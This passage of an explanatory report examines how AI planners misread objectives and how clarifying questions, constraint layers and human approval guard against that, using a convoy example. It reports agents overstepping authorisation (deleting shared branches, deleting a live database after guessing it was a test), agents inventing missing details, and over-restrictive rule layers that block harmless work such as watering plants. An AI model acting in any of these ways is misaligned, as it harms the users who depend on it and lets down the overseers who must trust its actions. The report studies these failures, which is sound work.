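KnowNo met its targets for correct plans, but it asked for help in most trials. A simpler method tuned to the same planning success asked even more often, in every food-sorting trial and 81% of the kitchen trials. The robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks because its arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, and the guarantee doesn't cover those failures.

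The guarantee also assumes that the text describes everything relevant in the scene, that people answer faithfully, and that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the old ones. The last assumption is especially doubtful for military orders, because the enemy is trying to create situations that the staff hasn't seen. Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee only covers the average failure rate, so a planner that fails on 10% of orders could still fail on the most important ones.

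A more basic limit is that "correct" means whatever the person marked as correct when collecting the past cases, or chooses when the robot asks. A commander who hasn't thought of the water pipe will choose Route A, and the choice will count as a success for KnowNo even though the hospital loses its water. The "not listed" option doesn't help someone who has no other route in mind. A planner can therefore fully meet the guarantee and still cause harm on every trip.

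### Later methods for asking

Several successors keep KnowNo's statistical core. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model as well as calibrating its scores. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) calibrates a model that checks a robot's proposed actions, and penalises it for leaving any suitable action out of the set. This discourages the checker from guessing an unstated preference and makes it offer the user all the plausible choices. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also points to work that separates ambiguity from difficulty. Asking the commander can clear up an ambiguous order, but it won't help a planner that understands the order and struggles to find a route.

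Other researchers try to relax the assumption that the future resembles the past. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that conformal guarantees "collapse" when conditions change. Their planner monitors a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, generates artificial data for its current value and recalibrates on that data. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past cases whose wording resembles the new one, which kept the guarantee closer to its target on a test of general knowledge. Both approaches work only if the system can measure the change. A convoy planner could adjust for heavier traffic, but not for the number of trucks crossing the water pipe, because nobody would have thought to monitor it.

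The more immediate problem with language model agents is that they don't ask enough questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely respond to one by asking for clarification. Giving them relevant documents improved their answers but made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. A staff that gives its planner more background material may therefore get a better plan but fewer warnings about what the material doesn't settle. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one test in which agents tended to invent missing details for software commands, and another in which ten models asked less than they should, especially later in conversations.

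Training may change this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model to decide when a question is worth asking and to choose one that recovers the missing fact. In its example, a user asks for a company's loss figure from a table covering two years. Timing also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that a late question may come after the agent has taken irreversible actions. The commander's answer about the evacuation road is most useful before the trucks reach the turning for Route B.

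These methods can be hard to test. Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026), in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, gave their planner a component that asks up to three rounds of questions. But they found that none of the 39 instructions they used to compare versions of the planner was ambiguous, so the comparison couldn't measure the component's benefit.

Pourasghari and colleagues also describe a 2026 method that chooses questions by their expected value of information, meaning how much the answer should improve the decision. Take the convoy planner that gives a 5% chance to the wider goal of evacuating patients. Without asking, its best expected cost is 55. If it asks, it can choose Route A when evacuation matters and Route B when it doesn't, for an expected cost of

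0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 45 = 45.75

The question is worth 9.25 minutes, so the planner should ask if an answer would take less time than that. But the calculation covers only harms that the planner already considers possible. It gives a question about the water pipe a value of zero, so the planner never asks it.

A planner could still learn whether the pipe matters by asking about whatever is unfamiliar: "Route A crosses a marked water pipe that no loaded convoy has crossed before. Does that matter?" This combines the novelty detection of inverse reward design with a question. An officer might raise an oddity in much the same way in a backbrief, when explaining a plan to the commander before carrying it out. Asking works because people can recognise a harm they would never have listed. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) similarly assumes that designers know the true reward only implicitly.

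Choosing which oddities to mention is difficult. A detailed map of Route A might also show a new fence, a repainted bridge and dozens of other things that no convoy has passed before. The planner needs some knowledge of what a hospital depends on to list the pipe near the top, and the commander needs enough time to read down to it.

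## Can constraint layers stop a plan that defeats its purpose?

A commander who has no time to check every oddity on a map may still be able to list a few things a convoy must never do. A constraint layer enforces that list separately from the objective. The planner still minimises time to arrival, but only among plans that break none of the rules.

### Weld and Etzioni's two kinds of rule

An early version of the idea worked inside the planner itself. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni describe a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. To prevent this, they define two kinds of rule. Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ the state after the j-th of n actions, and read "⊨ C" as "C is true in that state":

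dont-disturb(C): if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wⱼ ⊨ C for every j from 1 to n

restore(C): if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wₙ ⊨ C, unless the goal requires C to be false

A dont-disturb rule applies throughout the plan, while a restore rule applies only at the end. The rule for the disk example is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

This means that every file f must either have a copy on tape or still exist. Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each rule. If it finds a conflict, it must respond in one of four ways:

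1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new harm and the planner may add it.
2. **Confront.** If the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, the planner adds a subgoal of making that condition false.
3. **Evade.** If the rule leaves a way out, such as a copy on tape, the planner adds a subgoal of using it.
4. **Refuse.** The planner drops the action and looks for another.

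If the planner considers deleting `paper.tex`, it can't disavow the effect, because the file exists, or confront it, because deletion always removes a file. So it must copy the file to tape first or free the space another way. If no safe plan reaches 90%, it refuses the order.

Once the planner has a safe plan, it applies restore rules by adding clean-up goals for whatever the plan disturbs, such as compressing mail files again after searching them. If it can't achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and keeps the plan. Dont-disturb rules therefore override the user's order, which overrides restore rules.

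For the convoy, `restore(clear(evac-road))` would permit Route B as long as the trucks moved off at the end, but `dont-disturb(clear(evac-road))` would rule it out.

Each check takes little time, but the method assumes that the planner knows the starting state completely and that nothing else changes the world. The clean-up phase can also fail even when a tidier plan exists, because the planner doesn't reconsider how it reached the main goal. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, partly, they thought, because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and reported no experiments.

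### Avoiding side effects without a list

Dont-disturb rules protect only what somebody has listed. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, tried to reduce side effects in general. The simplest of their methods looks for the plan that changes the fewest facts beyond those in the goal. Another looks for the plan that leaves other people, animals or machines able to reach the most goals of their own. It gives each plan π a score to minimise:

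score(π) = Σ w(G, i) · I(agent i can no longer reach goal G after π)

Here w is the importance of the goal, and I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

In the paper's main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. Animals can't cross the oil, so the direct route cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. The truck can clean at most three squares on the way.

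| What the planner minimises | Facts changed | Animals' goals cut off | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond reaching the factory | 17 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 s |
| Changed facts | 13 | 3 of 3 | 20.2 s |
| Goals cut off | not reported | 1 of 3 | 38.0 s |

Minimising the number of changed facts left fewer side effects but still stranded both animals. In a floor-painting problem, it made a goal unreachable that the ordinary plan had left reachable. The number of changes is itself a proxy, and a poor one when a single change matters more than ten others. Counting the goals that a plan makes unreachable worked much better, but every method took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning.

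In the convoy example, the goal-based method would penalise Route C, because the ambulances' fuel is still missing after the supplies arrive. It would not penalise Route B if the trucks then moved off, because it assumes others act only after the plan has finished. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also point out that a planner needs symbols for the things it might damage. Engineers usually write a planning model by hand for one task, so many side effects have no symbol. Models learned from data may describe far more of the world. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that underspecified objectives may then become an important problem for symbolic planners too.

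### "Never block the evacuation road" as a formula

Many newer layers express their rules in linear temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary true-or-false logic. The operator G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". The convoy rule is

G ¬blocked(evac-road)

A plan that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ satisfies the rule if the road is clear in all of them:

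blocked(evac-road) ∉ sᵢ for every i from 0 to n

The PDDL goal `(clear evac-road)` tests only the final state, sₙ, but the language's extension PDDL3 can express the full rule. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz and colleagues (2022) study the simple case of a condition that must stay false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition, so it can abandon them early.

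A constraint layer can check a whole plan before it starts or each action just before it happens. When it finds a violation, it can block the action, repair the plan or switch to a safe fallback, such as holding the trucks at the depot. In the convoy example, the layer rejects the plan for Route B because it puts trucks on the evacuation road. The planner then returns the fastest remaining route.

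| Rules in force | Route chosen | Minutes (the objective) | Commander's true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | 45 | 245 |
| Keep the evacuation road clear | C | 50 | 150 |
| Keep the road clear and leave the ambulances' fuel alone | A | 60 | 60 |

The road rule cuts the true cost from 245 to 150, but Route A's true cost is only 60. The objective still doesn't reward sparing the fuel, so the planner replaces one harm the objective omits with another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the same tendency for optimisation to use up anything that is neither included in the objective nor otherwise protected.

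Adding a correct rule can make the result worse. Suppose again that Route A crosses the hospital's shallow water pipe, which raises its true cost to 360. With only the road rule, the convoy takes Route C at a cost of 150. When the fuel rule is added, the convoy takes Route A and crushes the pipe. Both rules protect something the commander values, but together they exclude every route except A, and no rule covers the harm A causes.

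### Shields

A constraint layer that checks trucks at the edge of the evacuation road may stop them too late. If Route B runs through a gorge where trucks can't turn round, the layer has to stop them before they enter it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a layer that plans ahead in this way, called a shield.

The designer supplies a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. A program treats the two as a game, in which the environment may make any move that the model allows. It calculates W, the set of states from which the system can go on keeping the rule whatever the environment does. In state g, after observation l, the shield permits only the actions

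safe(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where δ gives the next state. For example, a hot-water tank must stay below 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds, and sometimes no water drains out. From 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could bring the level to 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93.

A shield can give the learning system a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the system choose and then step in to replace an unsafe action with a safe one. Replacement works even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. But the policy may keep choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

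Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the rule and block an action only if the model shows it could lead to a violation. The proof holds only if the model covers everything the real environment can do. If a convoy shield's model left out breakdowns, the shield would let trucks onto a narrow crossing where one stalled engine could block the ambulances. Still, the model can be much simpler than the task. The tank's shield has to include water levels and the valve, but not how the heater uses energy, which the learning system has to work out.

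### Arkin's ethical governor

Constraints are easier to specify for weapons than for convoys, because lawyers have already written many of the prohibitions. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a layer that restricts an autonomous weapon to actions consistent with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin's group, the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab, names the Geneva Convention among its sources.

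The governor stores each constraint in logical form. If it has to intervene, it warns the operator of a possible infraction and notifies the planner. The planner can then change its tactics or the whole mission to find a lawful plan, so the governor does more than veto plans.

A governor could have supplied the limit missing from Drinkall's simulated air wars, where the instructions didn't mention the law of war. The menu labelled some targets as purely civilian, so a short rule would have excluded them. Real targets don't come with such labels, and a governor that got the facts about a target wrong could permit an unlawful strike while following all its rules.

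The evidence for the governor consists of a prototype and a demonstration. Paul Hyman, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, asked whether the US Defense Department intended to use the design, and Arkin said he didn't know.

### AgentSpec and RoboGuard

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for writing rules for language model agents. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. The convoy rule might be

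```
rule @keep_evac_road_clear
trigger drive
check enters_evac_road
enforce stop
end
```

Someone still has to program the check `enters_evac_road`. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user for approval, carry out a fixed action such as increasing a car's following distance, or make the model reconsider.

RoboGuard, from Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, starts from rules in plain language. In the experiments there were three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. The system works in three steps:

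1. A language model that never receives the user's order reads the rules and the robot's current map. It writes temporal-logic rules about the particular places and objects on the map.
2. A program turns these rules into an automaton, which moves from state to state as it reads the planned actions.
3. If the automaton finishes in a safe state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise the layer discards the plan and falls back on the safety rules alone.

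The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes this as changing unsafe plans as little as possible, but the published algorithm either keeps the whole plan or replaces it.

| Test | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec: hazardous household tasks completed | 0–79%, depending on the hazard | 0% |
| AgentSpec: safe household tasks completed | 58.62% | 54.26% |
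| RoboGuard: harmful orders carried out in simulation, using manipulated prompts | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboGuard: safe orders carried out in simulation | 100% | 100% |

AgentSpec also stopped more than 90% of unsafe program runs and kept simulated cars within the law in all eight driving scenarios. Its checks took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an agent's whole run.

These results measure how well the layers enforce rules against known hazards. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so the test did not cover hazards that nobody had described. The small loss on safe tasks also shows that a layer can obstruct useful work.

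When the researchers had OpenAI's o1 write the rules instead, the results were worse. Its rules for household tasks had 95.56% precision but only 70.96% recall, so they missed more than a quarter of the unsafe cases. Given a vague requirement about pouring liquids safely, the model banned all pouring, including watering houseplants. Its speed limit for bad weather applied only in the fast lane. Newer models might avoid these mistakes, but an incomplete objective contains the same kinds of mistake.

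RoboGuard was tested on deliberately harmful orders, not vague orders given in good faith. When the researchers gave the harmful orders plainly, the unprotected planner carried out only 1.3% of them. So the fall from 92.3% to 2.3% doesn't show how much the layer would help an honest commander. However, one of the seven tested behaviours, blocking an emergency exit, closely resembles the convoy's fault.

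RoboGuard's ability to derive a specific rule from a general one is more relevant. In one trial, the robot's map showed no people at first. When the robot discovered a person, the layer generated a rule that stopped the robot from driving into them. A convoy layer with the general rule "do not obstruct medical care" might likewise derive rules about the evacuation road, the ambulances' fuel and even the water pipe, if all three were on its map.

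This moves the problem of interpretation into the constraint layer. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the derived rules, but note that safety still depends on those rules matching what the designer meant. The failures they observed came from missing or unsuitable rules. In one set of simulated environments, the rate of harmful behaviour rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model was prevented from reasoning step by step before writing the rules.

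### Safe actions and finished tasks

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of safety methods for language model agents and consider monitoring agents while they act the most mature way to enforce rules. One system, ProbGuard, uses records of past runs to estimate the chance that an agent will soon break a rule. In a household study it cut unsafe actions by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

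Another study in the review gave a much less encouraging result. The agents handled customer transactions, and the layer blocked up to 94% of their unsafe actions. Yet in most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. The measure was

safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly with every rule kept) / (all tasks)

A layer that blocked every action would stop all unsafe actions but have a safe success rate of zero. In the convoy example, this would be a rule that closes every road, which protects the ambulances but leaves the hospital without supplies. Counting blocked actions doesn't show whether the agent found an acceptable way to finish. The study used two fairly small models, so some tasks may have been too hard for them even without the layer.

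Constraint layers don't always reduce task completion. Agent-C, a system that replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one, raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. Replacing a forbidden action can therefore preserve the user's purpose better than blocking alone, at least when a permitted alternative exists.

Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating, "Very Low", to the main claims based on ProbGuard, the transaction study, and AgentSpec and Agent-C, which means that larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures. Each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow settings, and nobody has replicated the transaction study's numbers. Two other benchmarks showed a similar gap between safety and task completion. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following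 every safety rule. In the other, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably. The general pattern therefore has better support than the specific figures of 94% and 5%. The survey recommends rules that cover whole plans and a way to find a new safe plan after a violation.

### Are prohibitions easier to state than a purpose?

One objection to constraint layers is that somebody has to specify the constraints too. A commander who forgot the evacuation road when writing the objective may forget it again when writing the rules, and a language model that mistranslates goals can also mistranslate prohibitions.

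A few prohibitions are easier to state than a whole purpose. Commanders write a new objective for each order, often in a hurry, but medical officers could write "never block the evacuation road" once and apply it to every convoy. They wouldn't have to decide whether a blocked road is worth 200 minutes or 300. If all the rules have Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb form, new ones also can't contradict old ones, because a plan that does nothing satisfies them all. The AgentSpec experiments offer some support, since twelve rules covered 250 household hazards, and a single rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of them.

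That saving depends on the same hazards recurring. Household robots often encounter spilled water, but a military staff may encounter a shallow water pipe only once. A short list also works badly when a prohibition has exceptions. The road rule would forbid Route B even if patients needed blood within 45 minutes. Adding "unless lives depend on it" would require the layer to weigh the patients waiting for blood against those waiting for an ambulance, which is the kind of trade-off the rule was supposed to avoid. For a similar reason, the designers of ACAS X penalized a first reversal instead of banning it.

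The reply is therefore convincing for harms that recur, that the system can detect, and that almost nothing would justify. For other harms, the objective still needs to be right, because the planner uses it to choose among the plans the rules allow. A staff that gave the ambulances' fuel its proper weight in the objective would get Route A with the road rule alone. For rare exceptions such as the urgent blood delivery, the layer can stop the convoy and refer the decision to the commander.

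## Does human confirmation catch a misread objective?

Asking the commander to confirm a plan helps only if the commander can see what is wrong with it. A person can be asked to confirm a goal, a plan or a single action, and each gives the approver different information.

### Approving the goal, the plan or the action

| What the commander approves | What the screen shows | Chance of spotting the blocked road |
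|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Minimise minutes to arrival" | Small, because nothing mentions the ambulances |
| Plan | "Route B, 45 minutes" | None, unless the commander knows where Route B runs |
| Plan with side effects | "Route B, 45 minutes; trucks on the evacuation road for 30 minutes" | Good |
| Single action | "Truck 1: turn left at the mill" | Small, unless the commander knows where the turn leads |

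A commander who reviews the goal before approving it can still correct the objective for every route. But the commander has to predict how a planner might pursue that goal, and has already overlooked the evacuation road once.

The summary "Route B, 45 minutes" is misleading because it shows only the figure the planner optimised. If the planner has the wrong objective, a plan that scores better on that objective still looks more attractive to the user.

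Approving actions one at a time gives the commander the most detail, but doesn't show how the actions fit together. The commander might approve forty reasonable turns, and the one that matters might come up when the trucks are already in a gorge where they can't turn round.

An agent can also mistake approval of a goal for approval of an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

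Automatic checks can also misread what a user has authorised. Anthropic tested a classifier that stands in for the human approver. Of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

### Backbriefs

In a military backbrief, a subordinate explains to the commander how they intend to carry out an order and how their plan serves the order's purpose, before anyone moves. A readback shows only that the subordinate heard the order. A backbrief for the convoy might be: "We'll take Route B so that the hospital has its supplies in 45 minutes. Our trucks will be on the evacuation road for half an hour." The commander can then correct the plan or explain the part of the purpose that the subordinate missed.

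A search program can give only a minimal backbrief, such as "Route B, because it takes the fewest minutes". Even that might prompt the commander to ask what else the program considered. A language model agent can give a fuller account, but it might describe the commander's wishes correctly and still act on a different objective. It is safer to work out the side effects from the plan itself, for example by comparing each truck's path with the roads marked on the map. Anthropic similarly withholds the agent's own messages from its classifier, so that they can't influence its decisions.

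Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, a partial equivalent of a backbrief. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. People therefore seem to engage more with plans. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how many misread objectives they catch. A direct test would have agents brief people on plans with planted side effects, include a statement of purpose in only some of the briefings, and compare how many people object.

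### What a 93% approval rate can and can't show

Before August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, but didn't give a sample size or period. In August 2026 it gave a newer figure of 97%, which it took as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That month it made an automatic check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, although users can still choose manual prompts.

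The approval rate alone can't show whether users review requests carefully, because it also depends on how many requests deserve refusal. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are harmful, a careful user refuses exactly those 30. An inattentive user who refuses 30 at random will catch about one harmful request, but both users have an approval rate of 97%.

The rate also leaves out actions that never produce a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Adding more prompts could therefore reduce review if it leads more users to turn them off.

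To measure attention directly, Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

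Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its product can run without prompts. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where they had little to lose, so people guarding their own database might do better. But a command that follows from a misread objective can be harder to catch than a clearly dangerous one. A user who has asked for a clean-up expects a command that deletes a branch, and may not notice that it names the wrong one.

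Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work users did in each mode.

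### Automation bias

A recommendation can also sway an approver who is paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject the system's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) studied both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The researchers had randomly set whether each recommendation was right or wrong.

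Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from an AI system, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the advice was often right, so a switch was not necessarily an error. These rates therefore measure how much the advice influenced people, which is only indirect evidence of bias.

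In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared their errors with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

| Response to AI advice | Cadets | Public |
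|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public sample did. Their training may be the reason, but they also took the test three years later, in 2025, when AI tools were more familiar.

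The last row probably overstates algorithm aversion, because its total seems to include trials in which a person's first answer already matched the AI's advice, so they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues report 1,592 trials for the public sample, close to the expected number of easier rounds with any AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560).

These participants could check the advice against a picture of the aircraft. A commander who sees only "Route B, 45 minutes" has no such evidence and must notice a problem that isn't shown on the screen. When someone fails to act because the system gave no warning, psychologists call it an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues did not test for these errors, so the cadets' 8.3% is a poor guide to how often trained officers would miss the evacuation road.

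People may also check a more accurate planner less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with systems that were consistently very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. After 99 good convoy plans, the commander may check the hundredth less carefully.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy on autonomous weapons calls for human judgement but does not require a person to approve every strike. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary doesn't define "appropriate".

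The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such systems before formal development and again before fielding. They approve a design and its intended uses, often long before anyone knows the particular target.

One provision requires a system to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for input. The definition of an "unintended engagement" includes collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent, so a strike that met its formal goal could still count as a failure. The interface must make clear which actions the system will perform and give feedback on its status, but the rules for it do not mention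 a plan's side effects.

The directive would not cover the supply convoy, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. An army could comply with it and still let a planner send trucks down Route B without human confirmation.

These provisions come from the January 2023 text, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed as the latest version in March 2026. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hasty revision and asked how the department would offset any changes that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

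### The Chinese ship and the Minab school

Two incidents from the 2026 war with Iran raise questions about human approval, but their reported causes point to false information more than to a misread objective.

In the spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported that the claim was false and that AI had helped to produce the report, citing four anonymous sources in their CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. US forces had prepared to intercept the ship. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to Mehta (2026) in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

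Accounts of CNN's story differ on who made the mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to an analyst, while Ruberry's *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (2026) attributes it to a chatbot. In either case, the error was factual. If the cargo had been what the report claimed, intercepting the ship might have served the commanders' purpose. Stating that purpose better would not have helped an approver, who needed to know where the claim about the cargo came from and whether anyone had independently confirmed it. People did stop the operation, though late, so the incident is also evidence that human checks can work.

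The strike on the girls' school in Minab had far worse consequences. Media reports list outdated intelligence among its causes. If the people who approved the strike believed the building was still a military site, the fault was false information, as in the ship report. An approver could have understood the strike's purpose perfectly and still approved it. For a misread objective to be the cause, the targeting system or its users would have had to know the building was a school and select it anyway because the objective gave no weight to that fact. The reports of outdated intelligence make this less likely, but they do not show what the approvers saw or how long they had to check it.

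Time was a concern at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, where witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### How could confirmation work better?

| Change | Effect on the convoy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | One request for the whole route instead of forty for its turns | The request may not mention the blocked road |
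| Approval only for irreversible steps | A request before the trucks enter the gorge | The system must recognise which steps are irreversible |
| Stated side effects | "Trucks on the evacuation road for 30 minutes" | The system can report only effects that its model includes |
| More time | Ten minutes to study the map | The supplies arrive later |

Stating side effects addresses a misread objective most directly, because it shows the commander something the objective leaves out. The other three changes mainly help people pay attention to what is already on the screen.

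The list of side effects has to be short, or reading it becomes another routine task. It should also include effects whose importance the planner can't judge, such as loaded trucks crossing the hospital's water pipe.

Refusals fell from 17% to 5% over long sessions, which supports using fewer prompts. But tiredness or growing familiarity with the agent could explain part of the fall, so halving the number of prompts might not bring refusals back to 17%.

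Requiring approval only for irreversible steps would further reduce the number of approval requests, but an agent can misjudge which steps those are. By its own account, the agent that deleted PocketOS's live database had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment. If it had been told to ask only before irreversible damage to live systems, it might not have asked. A rule about reversibility also has to cover an action's consequences. In the convoy example, the trucks can leave the evacuation road again, but a patient may die in an ambulance waiting behind them.

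The evidence on time limits is less clear. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But the harder rounds differed in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result does not isolate the effect of time.

The changes can be combined. For example, a staff could ask for one approval of the whole convoy plan, with its main side effects listed, while the trucks are still at the depot.

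### Is there time for confirmation in combat?

The main objection to requiring approval is that an enemy won't wait for it. This objection is strongest for missile defence, where an operator may have only seconds to respond. Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised systems from senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. The exempt systems may target only equipment, not people, and an operator must be able to stop them.

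Speed carries risks even in missile defence. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after a Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed. The established practice of favouring the automatic settings contributed to the deaths.

The objection is weaker for planned strikes and supply runs. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that the Maven targeting system gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. A ten-minute review would still leave the process much faster than before. If ten officers had divided up the 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran and each worked 12 hours, they would have had about seven minutes per target (10 × 720 / 1,000 = 7.2). That may be enough to check the date of an image or look for a school on a map, but not to investigate a doubtful case.

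Whether a check is worth the delay depends on how often plans are wrong and how often the approver notices. Suppose that confirmation takes five minutes, and that catching a bad Route B plan saves the 185 minutes by which its true cost exceeds Route A's. If q is the share of plans with this fault and p is the chance that the approver catches it, the check is worthwhile when

q × p × 185 > 5

If one plan in ten has the fault, p, the share of faults the approver catches, must be above 27% for confirmation to save more time than it takes. An approver who caught 13.6% of the faults, as the testers in Anthropic's study did with dangerous commands, would save an average of 2.5 minutes per plan, but confirmation would take five. An approver who saw the side effects and caught 80% would save an average of 14.8 minutes.

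However, if patients will die unless blood arrives within 45 minutes, even a five-minute check would make the delivery too late, because Route B takes exactly 45. The staff would have to agree in advance with the medical officers on when an urgent delivery may use the evacuation road.
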